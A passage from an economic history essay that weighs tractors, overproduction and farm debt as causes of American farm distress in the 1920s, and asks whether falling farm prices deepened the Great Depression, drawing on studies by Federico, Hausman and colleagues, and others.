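Tractors could also displace families who farmed for themselves, because a farmer with a tractor could take over a neighbor's land. In the Dakotas, 44 per cent of early tractor buyers added land, by an average of 139 acres. In Illinois in 1916, about a third of the owners who found their tractors profitable had added about 120 acres each.

Farms had always needed to be the right size for their source of power. A chapter of George Ellenberg's *Mule South to Tractor South*, reprinted with Miller's *Book Review*, describes a 1918 study of South Carolina farms in which profits were highest at 20 to 23 acres per mule. A 30-acre farm was too large for one mule and too small for two, while a farm of 41 to 45 acres suited two mules and could compete with much larger farms. A tractor needed far more land than a mule to pay for itself.

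This effect is difficult to measure because large farms were also more likely to buy tractors. Olmstead and Rhode separated the two directions of causation using state data for eight years between 1920 and 1959. They assumed that the prices of tractors and gasoline, relative to wages, affected farm size only through tractor purchases. They also assumed that land rents and the date a state was settled affected tractor purchases only through farm size.

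The study measured tractor adoption by the odds, meaning the number of farms with a tractor divided by the number without. A 10 per cent increase in cropland per farm raised the odds by about 8 per cent, and a 10 per cent increase in the odds raised cropland per farm by about 2.4 per cent. Both effects were statistically significant, but they depend on the study's assumptions about prices and settlement, and state averages do not show what individual farmers decided.

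Between 1930 and 1940 the share of American farms with a tractor rose from 13.5 to 23.1 per cent. Olmstead and Rhode's estimate implies that this increase alone would have raised cropland per farm by about 17 per cent. But the average farm shrank slightly, from 157 acres in 1930 to 155 in 1935, as people took up small farms to get through the Depression.

The effect became clear only later. By 1960, tractors had made 1.72 million farm workers unnecessary. At that year's average of about 1.8 workers per farm, they would have been enough for about 956,000 more farms. On this rough calculation, the average American farm in 1960 would have had 239 acres without the tractor, instead of 297.

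## How much of the distress came from overproduction, and how much from debt?

Debt probably explains more of the farm distress of the 1920s than a general surplus of food. Farmers borrowed heavily to buy land just before prices collapsed, and foreclosures kept rising even after prices had partly recovered. Wheat growers faced a surplus late in the decade, but total farm output in Europe and the Americas grew slowly. Land no longer needed to feed horses added to that output, and any resulting fall in prices would have hurt farmers with mortgages most.

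### The case for a world surplus

Economists in the early 1930s were already blaming a world surplus for the farm crisis. The League of Nations report *The Agricultural Crisis* (1931) collected the views of experts from about thirty countries, and Vladimir Timoshenko's *World Agriculture and the Depression* (1933) made a similar case. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger later described the 1920s as a decade of "structural deflation".

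In *Not guilty?*, Federico (2005) sets out the overproduction argument in order to dispute it. On this account, farmers outside Europe plowed more land and bought more machines during the war. Demand then grew too slowly to absorb the extra output, because Europe's population was growing more slowly than before 1914 and people spend little of any extra income on food. Merchants stored part of the surplus, often using short-term loans, and the rest pushed prices down, so farmers were already financially weak when the Depression began.

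Federico objects that this account relies on a few crops, such as wheat, sugar, coffee and rubber. It mostly leaves out livestock products, which made up 44 per cent of world farm output before the war.

### Prices and stocks before 1929

Federico first checks whether farm prices fell relative to other prices, a ratio known as the farm terms of trade. On one index of world trade, they halved between 1917 and 1921 and then partly recovered. In the late 1920s they were about 15 per cent lower than in 1910–13 but 10 per cent higher than in the early 1900s. Four of the five US measures he compares were back at their prewar level by 1929.

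His table shows the terms of trade falling by more than 10 per cent in six of thirteen countries: Argentina, Australia, Britain, Denmark, Ireland and Italy. Yet he writes that prices had fallen that much in only a few cases. In Australia and Denmark, which both exported food, prices fell during the war and its aftermath and then fell again by 1927–29. The surplus view fits those two countries better than it fits the United States.

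Stocks of unsold goods seem to support the surplus view more strongly, though Federico thinks both indexes of these stocks exaggerate their growth. Between 1925 and 1929 Timoshenko's index grew by 7.5 per cent a year and the League's by 11.3 per cent. In Timoshenko's index, cotton and raw silk made up 40 per cent, tea, coffee and sugar made up 37 per cent, and wheat made up almost all the rest.

Most of the figures also cover only the "visible supply" in ports and public warehouses, and leave out what farmers, traders and mills held. The visible share of world wheat stocks rose from 43 to 51 per cent between 1925 and 1929, so visible wheat stocks would have grown by 19 per cent (51 ÷ 43 = 1.19) even if total stocks had stayed the same.

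World wheat stocks averaged 14.7 per cent of a year's output in 1922–28, less than the 17.6 per cent of 1890–1913. They jumped to 24.5 per cent in 1929, after an exceptionally large harvest. This surplus came too late to explain why farmers were in trouble earlier in the decade.

### Comparing output with demand

By Federico's index, world farm output was about 20 per cent higher in 1929 than in 1911–13. It had grown faster in the twenty years before the war, by a third, and farmers had prospered. To judge whether the slower growth was still too fast, Federico compares what farmers produced with his estimate of how much food people would have wanted to buy. He covers the "Atlantic economy", meaning western Europe and the main countries that Europeans had settled overseas.

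His estimate of potential demand starts from 1911, which he treats as a year of balance:

potential demand = population × (income per head)^0.6 × (real farm prices)^−0.3

Each term is an index equal to 1 in 1911. The 0.6 is the income elasticity, which means people buy 0.6 per cent more farm products when their income rises by 1 per cent. The −0.3 is the price elasticity. Federico then divides output by potential demand, so a result above 1 indicates overproduction.

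| Assumption | 1925 | 1929 |
|---|---|---|
| Federico's main estimate | 0.928 | 0.915 |
| League of Nations output figures | 0.979 | 0.945 |
| Prices do not affect demand | 0.936 | 0.918 |
| Neither income nor prices affect demand | 1.041 | 1.090 |
| Wheat only | 1.015 | 1.204 |

Federico's main estimate is that farmers in 1929 produced 8.5 per cent less than people wanted. He finds a surplus in total output only if he assumes that demand grew no faster than the population, which he considers implausible because people buy more meat, sugar and coffee as they get richer.

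The result depends mostly on the income elasticity of demand. Federico's figures imply that between 1911 and 1929 the population grew by about 14 per cent and income per head by about a third, while real farm prices hardly changed. With an elasticity of 0.6, potential demand rises by 35 per cent (1.14 × 1.33^0.6 ≈ 1.35), but output rose by only 24 per cent, which implies a shortage. With an elasticity of 0.3, demand also rises by 24 per cent and there is no shortage, while any lower elasticity implies a surplus.

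There is good reason to think 0.3 is closer to the truth. If people had wanted 8.5 per cent more food than farmers produced, prices should have risen until demand matched supply, which would have taken a rise of roughly 30 per cent at a price elasticity of 0.3. Prices did not rise that much. Imports from Asia and elsewhere may have filled part of the gap, but the calculation is better evidence that supply and demand were roughly balanced than that food was short. Ezekiel and Bean held that American food consumption grew no faster than the population. If the same was true of Europe, there would have been a surplus of about 9 per cent.

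Federico also uses actual output to measure what farmers could have produced. Baker's estimate of 15 to 20 million idle acres in the United States equals about 5 per cent of the cropland harvested. Farmers might have planted some of this idle land if prices had been a little better, so capacity was probably somewhat larger than output.

#### Wheat was different

For wheat, Federico assumes an income elasticity of only 0.2 and a price elasticity of −0.1. Under these assumptions, output exceeds demand in every year from 1926 to 1929. Part of this surplus replaced Russian wheat, which had supplied 8 or 9 per cent of the Atlantic economy's needs in 1911. Without that part, the surplus would still be roughly 3 per cent in 1928 and 10 per cent in 1929.

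Some importing countries were also restricting imports. France raised its wheat tariff from 2.68 gold francs per 100 kilograms in 1926 to 16.24 in 1929, according to Fishback. American farmers exported about a fifth of their wheat and flour in the 1920s, so such tariffs could hurt them. Federico, however, thinks European tariffs had not yet done exporters serious harm.

#### Would farmers have kept producing too much?

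Federico also argues that farmers could have misjudged the market during the war, but were unlikely to keep making the same mistake for ten years when they could move to the cities instead.

Farmers could overproduce without making a mistake. Buying a tractor or planting more wheat, like giving up horses, could be profitable for each farmer even if he expected prices to fall.

### What Federico's figures show about horses

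Federico measures "gross output", which leaves out seed, animal feed and other products used on the farm, so oats that a farmer fed to his own horses don't count. If he sold two horses and planted wheat on the land that had fed them, the whole wheat crop would count as new output. If he grew corn for hogs there instead, the extra pork would count.

The measure should therefore capture most of the land that moved from feed to food. It could miss some of the change if Federico subtracted a fixed share of each crop as feed every year. For example, if he always subtracted 60 per cent of the oat crop, measured output would stay the same when farmers fed fewer oats to horses and sold more for oatmeal. He does not explain in the working paper how he estimated the amount of feed.

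American gross output was about 18 per cent higher in 1929 than in 1911–13. By then, farmers had freed about 26 million acres from growing horse feed, which added almost 10 per cent to the land available for everything else. If that land was as good as the rest, it accounts for about half of the growth in output. Without that land, output would have grown by only about 8 per cent, while the population grew by more than a quarter.

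Federico's results therefore make it hard to argue that the decline in horses flooded the market with food. But they don't rule out a price effect of 5 to 15 per cent, because that estimate compares actual prices with prices in a hypothetical 1929 in which farmers still kept all their horses.

#### The number of tractors

Federico doubts that mechanization after the war was important, partly because he counts only about 300,000 tractors in the United States in 1930. That figure is far too low for 1930, though it would be roughly right for 1920 or 1921. Olmstead and Rhode put the number at about one million by 1929, and a newspaper article from the period, preserved by the Foreign Language Press Service, gives 853,000.

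The error doesn't affect his main result, because his tests of prices, stocks and output don't use the number of tractors, and any extra food that tractors helped to produce is already in his output figures. But it weakens his case for dismissing mechanization as a cause of the growth in American output. Tractors probably had a much smaller effect in Europe, which had 130,000 in all by his figure.

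#### Which prices stayed low

Prices of individual products offer some support for the lost-feed explanation. Federico finds that the real prices of American cereals and meat never regained their prewar level in the 1920s, while those of dairy products, fruit and cotton rose above it. *Chief Causes of Mortgage Distress, Recent Adjustments, and Continuing Problems* (Jones and Durand, 1954) shows a similar order. Food grain prices in 1925–29 averaged 141 per cent of their 1910–14 level, compared with 145 for meat animals, 150 for cotton and 161 for dairy products.

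One would expect this pattern if land that had fed horses was producing more grain and meat. But Europe's recovery would also have lowered wheat and pork prices, and growing cities would have supported the price of milk. Food grains also leave out oats and corn, which horses ate far more often than wheat.

### The land boom and its debts

If total output roughly matched demand, the number of farm failures is puzzling. Federico finds that farmers' average real income fell by 55 per cent between 1917 and 1921 but was back at its prewar level by 1929. Farmers had still fallen behind other Americans, because the country's output per head was by then 30 per cent higher than before the war. *Agricultural Depression in the 1920's* (1985), an earlier study, is subtitled "Economic Fact or Statistical Artifact?"

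Foreclosures rose from 3.2 per thousand farms a year in 1913–20 to 10.7 in 1921–25 and 17.7 in 1926–29. That adds up to about 124 per thousand over the nine years after 1920, or roughly one farm in eight if no farm failed twice. The rate was highest in the late 1920s, when prices were fairly steady, which suggests that many farmers failed because of earlier commitments.

Most of those commitments came from buying land. The average value of land rose from $20 an acre in 1900 to $40 in 1910 and $69 in 1920, according to Jones and Durand. Rajan and Ramcharan (2012) report in *The Anatomy of a Credit Crisis* that, at the height of the boom, buyers often put down only 10 per cent of the price. A bank lent them half, and a second lender, often the seller, supplied the rest.

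Most of these loans required only interest payments until the end of the term, when the whole principal fell due. Borrowers expected to refinance, and lenders expected to sell the land easily if they had to foreclose. The board that supervised the new federal land banks was more careful, and in some areas it limited their loans to $100 an acre, even on land that had sold for over $400.

Between 1919 and 1921 total farm debt rose by 45 per cent in dollars but by 156 per cent in real terms, according to Federico. The real increase was larger because farm prices fell. A farmer who owed $1,000 when wheat was $2 a bushel could repay the loan with 500 bushels. If the price fell to $1, he needed 1,000. Mortgage interest alone took 16.6 per cent of farmers' income in 1921, and Federico thinks interest on all loans may have taken more than a quarter.

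Land lost almost 30 per cent of its value between 1921 and 1922, more than enough to wipe out a buyer's 10 per cent stake. Rucker and Alston (1986), in *The Effectiveness of Government Policies to Alleviate Agricultural Distress, 1925-1939*, note that mortgage debt kept growing until 1923. Some farmers were completing purchases they had agreed to before the crash, and others were turning unsecured loans into mortgages. Land kept losing value for the rest of the decade, even though farm incomes had partly recovered.

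Farmers as a group hardly paid down their debts. The total fell by about $2.4 billion between 1922 and 1929, but foreclosures wiped out $2.8 billion of debt, according to figures that Federico takes from the economist Raymond Goldsmith. Farmers who kept their farms therefore owed slightly more in 1929 than in 1922.

#### Comparing the cost of debt with the cost of low prices

Farmers still owed roughly $16 billion in 1929, since their debt had fallen by $2.4 billion, or about 13 per cent. At 6 per cent, the interest came to almost $1 billion a year. Mortgage debt on owner-operated farms had more than doubled between 1910 and 1920, so perhaps $550 million of this interest had been added since before the war.

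Low prices cost farmers about the same. The farm terms of trade were 95 in 1929, and gross farm income was $11.9 billion. Bringing the terms of trade back to 100 would have raised that income by about $630 million. The land freed from growing horse feed could account for some or all of that loss, but so could weak export demand.

Low prices cost every farmer who sold crops or livestock a small share of his receipts, but only those who had borrowed paid the interest. This explains how average income could return to its prewar level while foreclosures kept rising.

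### Where farmers lost their land

State records can show whether farmers failed more often where they had borrowed more. Alston (1983), in *Farm Foreclosures in the United States During the Interwar Period*, compared foreclosure rates across states from 1926 to 1940, counting bankruptcies and sales made to avoid foreclosure as well as legal foreclosures. He attributed foreclosures to low farm earnings compared with earlier years, overoptimistic expansion around the war, and the amount of mortgage debt.

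Foreclosures were more common where earnings had fallen furthest, where farmers had added the most improved land between 1910 and 1925, where land prices had risen most before the war, and where more farms had mortgages. Federico reports that a 10 per cent increase in the share of mortgaged farms raised the foreclosure rate by 1.4 per thousand, or about 7.5 per cent of the average rate.

Alston's data begin in 1926, so they miss the first wave of failures, and they include the Depression. The evidence on expansion is also somewhat weaker without Arizona, New Mexico and Wyoming, where improved land had increased by more than 1,000 per cent. The model as a whole still fits well without those states.

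In a simpler comparison, Jones and Durand found a correlation of 0.60 between the growth of a state's mortgage debt in 1910–20 and its rate of forced farm transfers in 1925–34. The correlation between forced transfers and rising land values was lower, at 0.46. Jones and Durand doubted that these figures were statistically reliable, partly because neighboring states had similar problems.

They also stressed local causes. On the Great Plains, settlers had started farms during unusually wet years, and the homestead laws limited them to plots too small for dry country. In Georgia, an insect called the boll weevil cut cotton yields by an estimated 45 per cent in 1921 and 44 per cent in 1922, just after the price of cotton had fallen by more than half.

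The spread of tractors did not follow this regional pattern of distress. The table combines Jones and Durand's rates of forced transfers with Olmstead and Rhode's regional figures for tractors.

| State | Forced transfers a year per 1,000 mortgaged farms, 1925–34 | Farms with a tractor in the surrounding region, 1930 |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 18 | 21.5% |
| Pennsylvania | 29 | 21.5% |
| New York | 32 | 21.5% |
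| Iowa | 73 | 26.5% |
| Georgia | 73 | 4.2% |
| South Carolina | 78 | 4.2% |
| South Dakota | 89 | 26.5% |

Georgia and South Carolina had among the highest foreclosure rates and very few tractors. New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania had many tractors and had lost large city markets for hay, but they were among the nine states with the lowest rates. Dairy farming, nearby customers and smaller debts probably protected them. Lost hay sales therefore cannot have been a leading cause of foreclosures, although lower national crop prices could still have harmed farmers in every state.

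### How local banks made the boom and bust worse

Farmers may have borrowed most where land was least suited to farming, so a correlation between debt and distress wouldn't by itself show that debt caused the distress. Rajan and Ramcharan tried to separate the effect of credit from the effect of crop prices by comparing counties within the same state. Banks at the time lent mostly to people nearby, so the number of banks in a county is a rough measure of how easily its farmers could borrow. The war raised the prices of some crops more than others, so Rajan and Ramcharan could adjust for how much each county gained from the boom.

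Land prices in 1920 were higher in counties with more banks, even after this adjustment. Rising crop prices also raised land prices more where credit was easier to get. The extra credit seems to have mostly increased debts rather than yields or the amount of machinery.

But banks may have opened where people already expected land to become more valuable. Rajan and Ramcharan therefore also used differences in banking rules between states and Federal Reserve districts, which affected how many banks a county had for reasons unrelated to its farmland. They concluded that easy credit raised land prices.

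After 1920, land prices fell further and more banks failed in the counties where credit had been easiest to get. Decades later, these counties still had lower land prices and fewer banks. This suggests that debt did lasting harm, since otherwise land should have lost only what it had gained in the boom.

In *Banking on the Boom, Tripped by the Bust*, Jaremski and Wheelock (2020) studied the balance sheets of individual banks in 18 farm states, recorded every two years from 1908 to 1920. They found that high crop prices led people to open new banks, which expanded their lending more than older banks did. By Jones and Durand's count, the number of commercial banks in the Great Plains and Mountain states rose from 4,712 in 1914 to 5,484 in 1919, and the average bank held only $416,000 in deposits.

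Jaremski and Wheelock found that banks responded more strongly to rising crop prices in states that insured deposits, and less strongly in states that required owners to put up more of their own money. The banks that expanded most during the boom were more likely to close in the bust. Land prices fell further in counties that lost more banks, probably because borrowing to buy a farm became harder.

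Both studies are strong evidence that debt deepened and prolonged the distress. They cannot show what share of all farm failures debt caused, because they compare places with more and less credit, and the fall in crop prices hurt every county. As of 1920, banks had also made only about 17 per cent of all farm mortgage loans, although many farmers owed them money for seed, livestock or machinery too.

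### How lost feed demand could have hurt farmers in debt

The decline in horses was too gradual to cause a financial crisis, but it could have made it harder for farmers to recover from one. No study has measured this effect, which is an inference from how fixed payments work.

Suppose two farmers each sell $2,000 of crops a year and spend $1,200 on wages, supplies and taxes. One has no debt and keeps $800. The other pays $400 in interest and keeps $400. If land freed from growing horse feed lowers crop prices by 5 per cent, each receives $100 less. The first farmer loses an eighth of his income and the second loses a quarter. If prices instead fall by 15 per cent, the first still has $500 but the second has only $100.

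Lower crop prices could also cause a borrower to lose his farm when his loan came due. Lenders judge land partly by what it can earn, so even a small fall in expected crop prices reduces the amount they will lend. A farmer who had paid his interest every year might then be unable to refinance. But land had already lost so much value by 1922 that many people who bought at the peak would have had this problem anyway.

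Research on foreclosures supports parts of this reasoning. Alston's *Farm foreclosure moratorium legislation* (1984) attributes the high foreclosure rate largely to mortgage payments that stayed fixed in dollars while earnings fell. Rucker and Alston found that farm failures in 1925–39 depended on past earnings, so several slightly worse years could together cause a farm to fail. Neither study separates the effect of land no longer needed for horse feed from other causes of low earnings.

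Horses may also have become less useful as collateral. Farmers often borrowed against their livestock, and the price of horses had fallen sharply. Olmstead and Rhode mention complaints from horse advocates that local banks accepted tractors as security but refused horses. A farmer who kept his team could therefore have found it harder to borrow than a neighbor with a tractor, even if their farms were equally profitable.

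Jones and Durand, however, judged that most farmers in the northwestern corn belt who had borrowed heavily to buy good land might have kept up their payments, and even slowly repaid their loans, if prices had stayed at their 1920s level. The small fall in prices that land freed from growing horse feed could have caused before 1930 was therefore probably not enough to ruin most indebted farmers, at least in that region.

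## Did the farm slump deepen the Great Depression?

Falling farm prices probably made the first year of the Great Depression worse, but tractors explain very little of the fall in prices. Farmers lost about a quarter of their real income in 1930 and bought far fewer cars and other factory goods. By one estimate, this accounts for 10 to 30 per cent of that year's fall in American output.

Some economists go further and argue that progress in farming caused the Depression. They claim that rising farm productivity lowered farm prices and that low farm prices spread the slump to the cities. The evidence for the second claim is much stronger.

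### How better farming could cause a slump

The fullest version of this argument is a model by Joseph Stiglitz and four other economists. It appears in *Sectoral Imbalances and Long Run Crises* (Delli Gatti, Gallegati and colleagues) and in a journal article, *Mobility Constraints, Productivity Trends, and Extended Crises* (Stiglitz, Greenwald and colleagues, 2012). They wanted to explain the slump after 2008, with manufacturing in the place of farming. The same steps could apply to work that AI takes over.

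The model has two sectors, farming and manufacturing, and labor is the only input in both. Output per farm worker rises while output per factory worker stays the same. The effect depends on whether farm workers can move to the cities.

If they can move, farmers must pay them as much as they could earn in a factory, minus the cost of moving. The price of food, measured in manufactured goods, is then:

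*p* = (1 − *f*) × *m* ÷ *a*

Here *m* is output per factory worker, *a* is output per farm worker, and *f* is the yearly cost of moving as a share of the city wage. If output per farm worker rises by 25 per cent, food becomes 20 per cent cheaper and farm workers earn as much as before. People do not want 25 per cent more food, so some farm workers take better-paid factory jobs, and everyone is better off.

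If farm workers cannot move, the same progress can make everyone poorer:

1. Nobody leaves farming, so total farm output rises along with output per worker.
2. Demand for food is inelastic, so the price falls by a larger percentage than output rises, and farmers receive less money in total.
3. Farm families buy fewer manufactured goods.
4. Factories need less labor. City wages fall, or, if employers do not cut wages, workers lose their jobs.
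5. City families spend less on food, which lowers farm prices again. The cycle continues until the economy settles at a lower level of employment.

Falling farm incomes also make it harder for workers to leave farming. Farmers kept most of their savings in land, buildings and equipment, which lost value when crop prices fell. Suppose progress makes 3 per cent of farm workers unnecessary in a year, but only 2 per cent can pay for a move. Farm incomes fall, and the next year even fewer can pay. Slightly faster progress could therefore trap workers on farms when they would otherwise have moved to the cities.

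In the model, government spending raises both city employment and farm prices, even though the slump began with new technology. Cutting city wages makes the slump worse, because city workers then buy less food. Helping people move usually raises employment. Delli Gatti and colleagues think the Second World War ended the Depression partly by moving people off farms, as well as by creating demand. The farm share of the population fell from 23.4 per cent in 1940 to 15.2 per cent by the end of the decade, and most of that fall came before 1945.

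### How well the assumptions fit the 1920s

The table compares the model's main assumptions with the American record.

| Assumption | Evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Farm productivity rose quickly | King's figures imply that output per farmer rose by only about 1.1 per cent a year between 1913 and 1928 | Weak |
| Demand for food was inelastic | Americans bought little more food when it became cheaper, though foreign buyers responded more | Strong |
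| Farm workers could not move | More people left farms than moved to them until the Depression | Only after the slump began |
| The cost of moving kept them on farms | Farmers had lost much of their savings, but the cities also had no jobs to offer | Unclear |
| City wages did not adjust fully | Delli Gatti and colleagues report that factory wages fell relative to the prices of manufactured goods, but millions were still out of work | Partial |
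| Farmers cut their spending more than others raised theirs | Farmers had heavy debts, and car sales fell most in farm states | Moderate |

The model's main problem is timing. It can explain how the slump began only if workers were stuck in farming before 1929, but they were still leaving in large numbers. The farm share of the population fell from 29.9 per cent in 1920 to 24.8 per cent in 1929.

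Delli Gatti and colleagues also date the steep fall in farm prices to August 1929, two months before the stock market crash. In the seasonally adjusted monthly index used in *Farm Product Prices, Redistribution, and the Early U.S. Great Depression* (Hausman, Rhode and Wieland, 2021), however, farm prices fell by only 2 per cent between July and December 1929, then by more than 20 per cent by the following September. Industrial production had peaked in July 1929 and was falling rapidly after October, so most of the fall in farm prices came after factories had begun to cut output.

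Farming was also too small to have caused the slump unless its losses had large effects on other industries. Between 1929 and 1932, gross farm income fell by about 7 per cent of 1929 GDP. Delli Gatti and colleagues put the loss at 13 per cent because they compare it with GDP in 1932, when GDP was much lower. Net farm income, which is income after expenses, fell by $4.4 billion, or about a tenth of the fall in GDP in current dollars.

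### Does cheaper food cancel the farmers' loss?

When food becomes cheaper, the money farmers lose stays with food buyers. The economist Nick Rowe raised this objection to Stiglitz in 2011, and Arnold Kling explained it on Econlib the same year. If producers sell a million gizmos for $1 less each, they lose $1 million, but everyone else has $1 million more to spend on other things. Total spending falls only if the producers cut their spending by more than everyone else increases theirs.

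In a simplified version of the model in Delli Gatti and colleagues' paper, farmers spend on factory goods exactly what they earn by selling food to the cities. The effect of cheaper food on factories then depends on what city families do with the money they no longer spend on food. Suppose they spend $10 less on food, so farmers buy $10 less from factories. If the families spend $8 of that $10 on factory goods and save the rest, factories lose $2 in sales. If they spend all $10 on factory goods, factory employment does not change, however far the price of food falls.

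Delli Gatti and colleagues give several reasons to expect farmers' spending to respond more than city families' spending. Farmers without savings had to cut back at once, while city families could wait to see whether cheap food would last. Farmers were also poorer, and poor people usually spend more of each extra dollar. In 1935–36, families with incomes below $500 spent 149 per cent of their income, while those with more than $20,000 spent 49 per cent. These figures are only indirect evidence, because they compare total spending with total income and do not show how much a family cut back after losing a dollar.

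Farmers in small communities also could not easily borrow to get through a bad year. About 68 per cent of the banks that failed between 1930 and 1932 were in places with fewer than 2,500 people.

#### DeLong and Sumner

The economist Brad DeLong defended the logic of the argument without fully accepting it. In a post that DeLong (2025) republished in *Hoisted from the Archives*, he doubted that rising manufacturing productivity was an important cause of the slump after 2008. He also added to the argument that when a sector produces too much, people invest less in it than usual, so investment falls along with farmers' spending.

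Scott Sumner, who blames the Depression mainly on tight money, called every step implausible in The Money Illusion's *Brad DeLong finds “coherence” in the Greenwald-Stiglitz Depression model* (2011). He made four main objections:

- People had been leaving farms since the late nineteenth century, and such a slow trend cannot explain a sudden slump.
- If people had wanted to save more than businesses wanted to invest, interest rates should have fallen in the 1920s. Short-term rates instead stayed between 3.5 and 6 per cent and rose late in the decade, while prices were fairly stable.
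- Farm incomes fell by between a third and two-thirds in the early 1930s, but national income fell by about half, so farming was not unusual.
- The central banks of the United States, Britain and France all tightened money in late 1929, which explains the timing better.

The model could partly explain the timing, since migration could stop suddenly once too few farmers could afford to leave. Delli Gatti and colleagues also suggest that farmers had been storing crops, hoping for better prices, until they ran out of space or credit and had to sell. But according to Federico's figures, wheat stocks jumped only in 1929, and migration had not stopped by then.

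Sumner's comparison of incomes is less convincing for the start of the slump. Hausman and colleagues report that real farm income fell by 25.1 per cent between 1929 and 1930, compared with 6.3 per cent for other personal income. Farmers therefore lost a much larger share of their income in the first year, even if other people's losses later matched theirs.

DeLong replied that the two sides start from different theories of what determines total spending. Stiglitz looks at the balance between saving and investment, while Rowe looks at the amount of money and how quickly people spend it. Sumner answered that the saving-and-investment approach does not explain total spending in dollars.

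Tight money and lost farm spending could both have deepened the Depression. Hausman and colleagues argue that the United States could have avoided much of the fall in farm prices by leaving the gold standard in 1930. If wheat became 30 per cent cheaper in Liverpool and the dollar lost 30 per cent of its value, an American farmer would receive the same number of dollars as before.

### Car sales in farm states

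Hausman and colleagues used car sales to look for the effect of low farm prices, because states recorded new registrations every month. Nationally, sales fell by 34 per cent between the spring and summer of 1929 and the same six months of 1930.

Car sales fell more in states where a larger share of people lived on farms. In a state where 40 per cent of people lived on farms, sales typically fell by about 5.5 percentage points more than in a state where 23 per cent did. The farm share alone accounted for 30 per cent of the variation between states. The link remained after adjustment for region, population, earlier car sales and drought.

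The kind of farming mattered too. Car sales fell about 5.7 points further where farms produced an extra $39 per person of cotton, tobacco, wool and grain other than corn. Prices for these products depended heavily on foreign demand and fell furthest in 1930. Production of milk, livestock, corn and other goods sold mainly at home had no clear link with car sales. This suggests that falling prices, rather than some other feature of rural life, reduced car sales.

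The evidence from Ohio is weaker and covers too few counties to settle the question. Hausman and colleagues found monthly figures for 50 of the state's 88 counties, which accounted for more than 80 per cent of its car sales. The share of a county's people living on farms had no clear relation to its fall in sales. Car sales fell more in counties that sold more crops per person, but this result disappears when the analysis gives larger counties more weight and adjusts for population and earlier car sales.

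Other goods followed the same pattern as cars. Between July 1929 and October 1930, retail sales in small towns and the countryside fell by 28 per cent, while sales at department and variety stores fell by 7 per cent. Car dealers also noticed the connection. In August 1930 a trade magazine printed a report from Iowa that grain prices were too low and farmers would not buy.

#### Why farmers cut back more than others spent

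Farmers had to make the same interest payments after their incomes fell. In 1930 farm mortgage debt equaled 190 per cent of net farm income, while home mortgage debt equaled 39 per cent of income outside farming. A farmer who had already borrowed as much as he could had little choice but to put off buying a car.

Hausman and colleagues could not test directly whether farmers with more debt cut back more. With only 48 states and the District of Columbia to compare, they could not separate the combined effect of debt and crops from the effect of each alone. Their earlier work gives some indirect support. When farm prices rose in the spring of 1933, car sales increased more in counties where more farms had mortgages.

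Many shops and manufacturers also passed on only part of the benefit of low farm prices to city families. Tobacco growers received 23 per cent less in 1930 than in 1929, but a pack of cigarettes cost 2 per cent more. The wheat in a 28-ounce box of cereal became 0.8 cents cheaper, but the retail price of the box fell by only 0.2 cents. Businesses kept the difference, and in a slump they had little reason to spend it on new factories.

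#### From car sales to the whole economy

Comparing states cannot by itself show how much total spending fell, because lower food prices helped people in every state. Hausman and colleagues therefore adjusted their result in four steps. The example below uses middle values for the two most uncertain steps.

1. Each extra percentage point of farm population went with a fall in car sales that was 0.32 points larger. Since 24.8 per cent of Americans lived on farms, this gives 0.32 × 24.8 = 7.9 points.
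2. Income per person in the more agricultural states was only about 66 per cent of the national average, which reduces the effect to 5.2 points.
3. If extra spending by city workers made up for half of the loss, 2.6 points remain.
4. If each dollar of lost spending reduced total spending by $2, the final effect is 5.2 points, or about 15 per cent of the national fall in car sales.

The table shows how the share of the fall in car sales changes with the last two assumptions.

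| Part of the loss that city workers made up for | Each lost dollar reduces spending by $1 | By $2 | By $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | 9% | 14% |
| 50% | 8% | 16% | 23% |
| 30% | 11% | 22% | 33% |

Hausman and colleagues summarize this as 10 to 30 per cent and assume that the share is about the same for output as a whole. Real GDP fell by 8.5 per cent in 1930, so lower farm prices would account for roughly 1 to 2.5 percentage points of that fall. Under the most cautious assumptions, the figure is less than half a point. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out the possibility that people delayed purchases when they saw farm prices falling and expected other prices to follow.

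Even at the top of the range, about two-thirds of the fall in output had other causes. Hausman and colleagues think the Depression lowered farm prices, and that farmers then made it worse by spending less. They do not claim that farm prices started it.

### Output fell in factories, not on farms

*Which U.S. States Suffered a Greater Great Depression and Why?* (Cheng, Crucini and Kim, 2026) shows why many accounts exaggerate the fall in farm production. Researchers usually adjust each state's farm income for inflation with the consumer price index. But farm prices fell much further than consumer prices, so a farmer who sold the same amount of wheat for less money can appear to have grown less.

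Cheng and colleagues built separate price indexes for farming and manufacturing in each state. The table shows how these indexes change the estimated fall in output between 1929 and 1932. The figures are simple averages of the 48 states.

| Sector | Using consumer prices | Using separate price indexes |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | −54% | −11% |
| Manufacturing | −39% | −21% |
| Services | −21% | −23% |

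With the corrected figures, manufacturing accounts for about a third of the national fall in output, although it produced only 27 per cent of income. Farming accounts for very little of the fall, though it would seem to account for about 7 percentage points if consumer prices were used instead.

The correction is convincing even though the farm indexes use only crop prices, because Ezekiel and Bean's figures for total farm output also show only a small fall. It rules out the idea that a collapse in farm production accounted for much of the Depression's lost output. But it does not contradict Hausman and colleagues, because farmers who grew as much as before and received less for it would still have bought fewer cars, and output would then have fallen in car factories.

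Cheng and colleagues also built a model of the 48 states, but it cannot test this explanation. It leaves out slow-moving prices, monetary policy and bank failures, and treats every change in output as a change in productivity. Their corrected figures improve the model's predictions of how farm prices changed relative to factory prices in each state. For the slump years, the correlation between predicted and actual changes rises from −0.20 to 0.29, but the predictions still explain less than a tenth of the differences between states.

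Farming mattered more for which states suffered most. Changes in corrected farm output varied widely from state to state, more than changes in manufacturing or services did.

### Evidence from other countries

Low farm prices also seem to have spread the Depression between countries. Madsen (2001), in *Agricultural Crises and the International Transmission of the Great Depression*, used data from 16 countries and found that falling farm prices reduced consumption, investment and the general price level. Madsen argues that this happened because people who lost income cut their spending more than those who gained raised theirs, cheaper land made it more expensive for farmers to borrow, and farmers who could not repay their loans weakened the banks. According to Hausman and colleagues, Madsen attributes a significant part of the fall in output to farm prices.

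Cause and effect are harder to separate in comparisons between countries. Wheat and cotton were priced on world markets, so a slump in large importing countries lowered farm prices everywhere. A country could suffer from lost exports of many other goods at the same time.

Federico is more skeptical and calls the link between rural bank failures, the banking panic of 1930 and the Depression "tenuous at best". He mainly asks whether farming was already in crisis before 1929, but farming could have been fairly healthy then and still have spread the slump once prices collapsed. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger blamed low farm prices for damaging confidence and banks, but doubted that differences in spending habits between farmers and others mattered much.

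### Did tractors cause the fall in farm prices?

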